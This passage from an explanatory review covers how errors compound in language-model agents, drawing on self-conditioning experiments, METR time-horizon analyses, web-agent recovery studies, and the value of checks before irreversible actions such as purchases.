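Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models become less accurate after making mistakes, using a task that required no planning or unfamiliar facts. They gave each model a list of five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored each turn by whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, so an earlier error did not automatically make later turns wrong.

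All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

This decline could come from the growing length of the history or from the mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by writing artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. With a history free of mistakes, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises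 because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

Qwen3's thinking models, which learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering, did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong.

Telling models to check their previous total worked less well. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the space available for their history, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Deleting older turns reduced self-conditioning, but this suits a running sum, where only the latest total matters, better than most tasks. An agent comparing five flights, for example, still needs the details of the first four.

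The summing task is artificial and allows no valid alternative route. Sinha and colleagues therefore also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for runs in which earlier mistakes seemed to cause later ones. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). One WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages depend on how the researchers read the annotations, and an agent may repeat itself because it never knew how to do the task. The artificial histories are stronger evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. They also fit the earlier finding that a failed tool call in the context makes small models more likely to repeat it.

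### From steps to hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides evidence on much longer tasks. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

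This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work, so the figures do not show how long a web agent can shop or book travel without failing.

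Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. The chance of success is then pᵀ, with T counted in minutes instead of steps. An agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this proposal after another researcher reanalysed METR's data. The reanalysis used a curve with one more parameter, k, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

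0.5^((t/h)ᵏ).

A k of 1 gives the constant rate, and a k below 1 means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. The value for people was about 0.37. The formula gives these success rates:

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant rate | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% |
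| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents therefore do better on long tasks than the constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones. The predictions differ most at high reliability. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds under the constant rate, but only up to about 3 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the k = 0.6 curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that such horizons are deeply uncertain.

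OpenAI's internal figures are also evidence against a constant rate. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the longer tasks take twice as long, a constant rate would predict 0.46² = 21% for them, while k = 0.6 would predict 31%. In March the two success rates were 23% and 13%, but a constant rate would have predicted 5% for the longer tasks. The comparison is rough because success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for some kinds of coding, and the longer tasks may have included a different mix of work.

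Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a constant failure rate in METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. At a constant failure rate, an agent that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21% of thirty-minute ones.

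A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate fall even if agents do not become more careful or repair more mistakes as they work. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 81% on the rest completes 51% of ten-step tasks and 42% of twenty-step ones, although its accuracy on each kind never changes. With a constant failure rate, an agent that completed 51% of the ten-step tasks would complete only 26% of the twenty-step ones. The time a task takes a person is also only a proxy for the number of steps, since an agent may need many actions where a person needs few.

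Time horizon estimates depend on how analysts treat the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the growth rate is more certain than any single horizon.

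### Leaving the path and coming back

Time horizons are based on whether agents finish tasks, so they cannot show whether a successful agent avoided mistakes or corrected them. Two studies of web agents tracked individual actions instead.

Shahnovsky and Dror measured how often agents returned to a person's route through WebArena tasks. They counted a deviation when an action did not carry out the person's current step, and a recovery when a later action carried out one of the next few steps. The agent that chose one action at a time recovered from 36% of deviations on average, and the one that planned everything in advance recovered from 31%.

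These percentages don't estimate r, because an agent that takes a valid detour counts as deviating even though it made no mistake, and if it finishes by another route, it counts as never recovering. Both agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, at a setting that makes its choices more random.

The same runs contain clearer signs of agents getting stuck. About a fifth of actions repeated the one before. The two agents averaged 15 and 20 steps, compared with 8 for a person. On the 96 tasks that required several items in the answer, a quarter of the step-by-step agent's runs and 29% of the planning agent's ended early because the agent kept repeating an action, issued invalid commands or reached the 30-step limit. Some actions failed for technical reasons, such as a scroll command in the wrong format, and the agent then repeated them.

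Chung and colleagues used the exact records from their ten websites to find where failed runs diverged from successful ones. They paired a failed run with a successful run of the same task and found the last state that both had reached. If the failed run made a mistake but later returned to a shared state, that mistake comes before this point. The comparison therefore identifies departures after which the failed run never returned to a state it shared with the successful run.

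For most agents, the most common wrong turn was opening the wrong item's page, which accounted for 33 to 79% of wrong turns, depending on the agent. An agent can leave that page by pressing "back", so the click itself rarely ruins the task. The agent fails because it does not detect the mistake or does not find the right item afterwards.

Other failed runs diverged from successful ones at the final action, such as adding an item to the basket or sending a reply. Some agents acted before gathering enough information, and others kept going after a successful run would have finished. OpenAI's agent used 64% of its extra actions to open more items and 32% to search, while two smaller agents used about half of theirs to move between pages.

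Agents based on the larger models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed 85% and 83% of the tasks, compared with 34 to 37% for the three small agents. The Claude agent used about nine meaningful actions per task, and the small agent Fara-7B about eight. If pᵀ held, their success rates would correspond to 98% and 88% accuracy per action. A ten-point difference in accuracy per action would then be enough to produce the roughly 50-point gap in task success.

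### What an agent can undo

A web page usually stays the same until the agent acts, whereas a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 15 metres during a one-second delay in its policy's response. The agent can reread the page, compare it with the instruction, go back or remove an item from the basket, and most of these corrections take only a few actions.

This difference affects Ross and colleagues' imitation-learning bound, uTe, where u is the loss from one mistake if an expert then takes over. If a car drives off a bridge, u is nearly the whole journey, but if a web agent sets the wrong search filter, u is an action or two. Most mistakes on the web are closer to the wrong filter, so a low error rate in the situations an agent itself reaches guarantees more for a web agent than for a car.

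Purchases, deletions and sent messages are hard to undo, and they can also make earlier mistakes permanent. An agent that picks the wrong travel date can still change it on the payment page, but not after buying a non-refundable ticket.

A check just before such an action is therefore far more useful than one just after it. Suppose an agent gets each of nine booking steps right 95% of the time and then pays. Without corrections, it buys the right ticket in 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of cases. If it compares the order summary with the instruction before paying and corrects 80% of wrong orders, its success rate rises to 63% + 0.8 × 37% ≈ 93%. If it made the same check after paying, it could only tell the user what went wrong.

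In Chung and colleagues' study, the premature final actions are more worrying than the wrong pages because such mistakes can be harder to undo. Even when the last item they opened was the right one, the small agents completed only 74 to 79% of tasks and the larger ones 87 to 94%. A wrong emoji is easy to remove, but a mistaken bank transfer may be hard to reverse.

Being able to undo an action also helps only if the agent notices the mistake. A driver can usually see the kerb approaching, but a form may accept the wrong date without showing an error, and the agent then carries on as if the date were right. Some time pressure remains too, since fares change and websites log users out.

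### Training on the agent's own attempts

The older results on compounding errors concern policies trained only on recordings of an expert. Many current agents are also trained with reinforcement learning. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers could once refine language models only on human demonstrations, but can now train them with rewards alone. During this training, the agent's own mistakes lead it to pages that no demonstrator visited, and it can learn which actions help it recover. DAgger provides similar experience, but relies on an expert's labels.

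The argument about purely imitation-trained policies therefore only partly applies to these agents, but it still matters when they encounter websites, error messages or pop-ups that their training did not include.

The running-sum experiment is consistent with a benefit from reinforcement learning but does not isolate it, because the thinking models also differed from the others in writing out their reasoning and in having earlier reasoning removed from their history. Written reasoning alone is not enough, since ordinary models that Sinha and colleagues prompted to reason step by step still made more mistakes after a bad history. The shorter history may explain part of the difference, because deleting old turns also helped ordinary models. Sinha and colleagues also found that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning.

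A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on recordings and another on its own attempts at the same tasks, then run both on the same interactive test. Two experiments mentioned earlier come close: Anderson and colleagues' 2018 comparison of two ways to train agents in simulated homes, and Gao and colleagues' retraining of a driving model. Learning from their own mistakes raised the home agents' success by about 2 points and the driving model's by more. But both learned from corrections that software supplied, not from rewards. Qu and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning for phone agents, but they scored both on recorded screens, where learning to recover from mistakes doesn't raise the score.

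The choice of reward also affects how an agent treats actions it cannot undo. If developers train it in a sandbox that they reset after every attempt, and reward only completed tasks, the agent gets the same reward for buying the wrong ticket as for running out of time. Most users would much rather have an unfinished booking than the wrong ticket.
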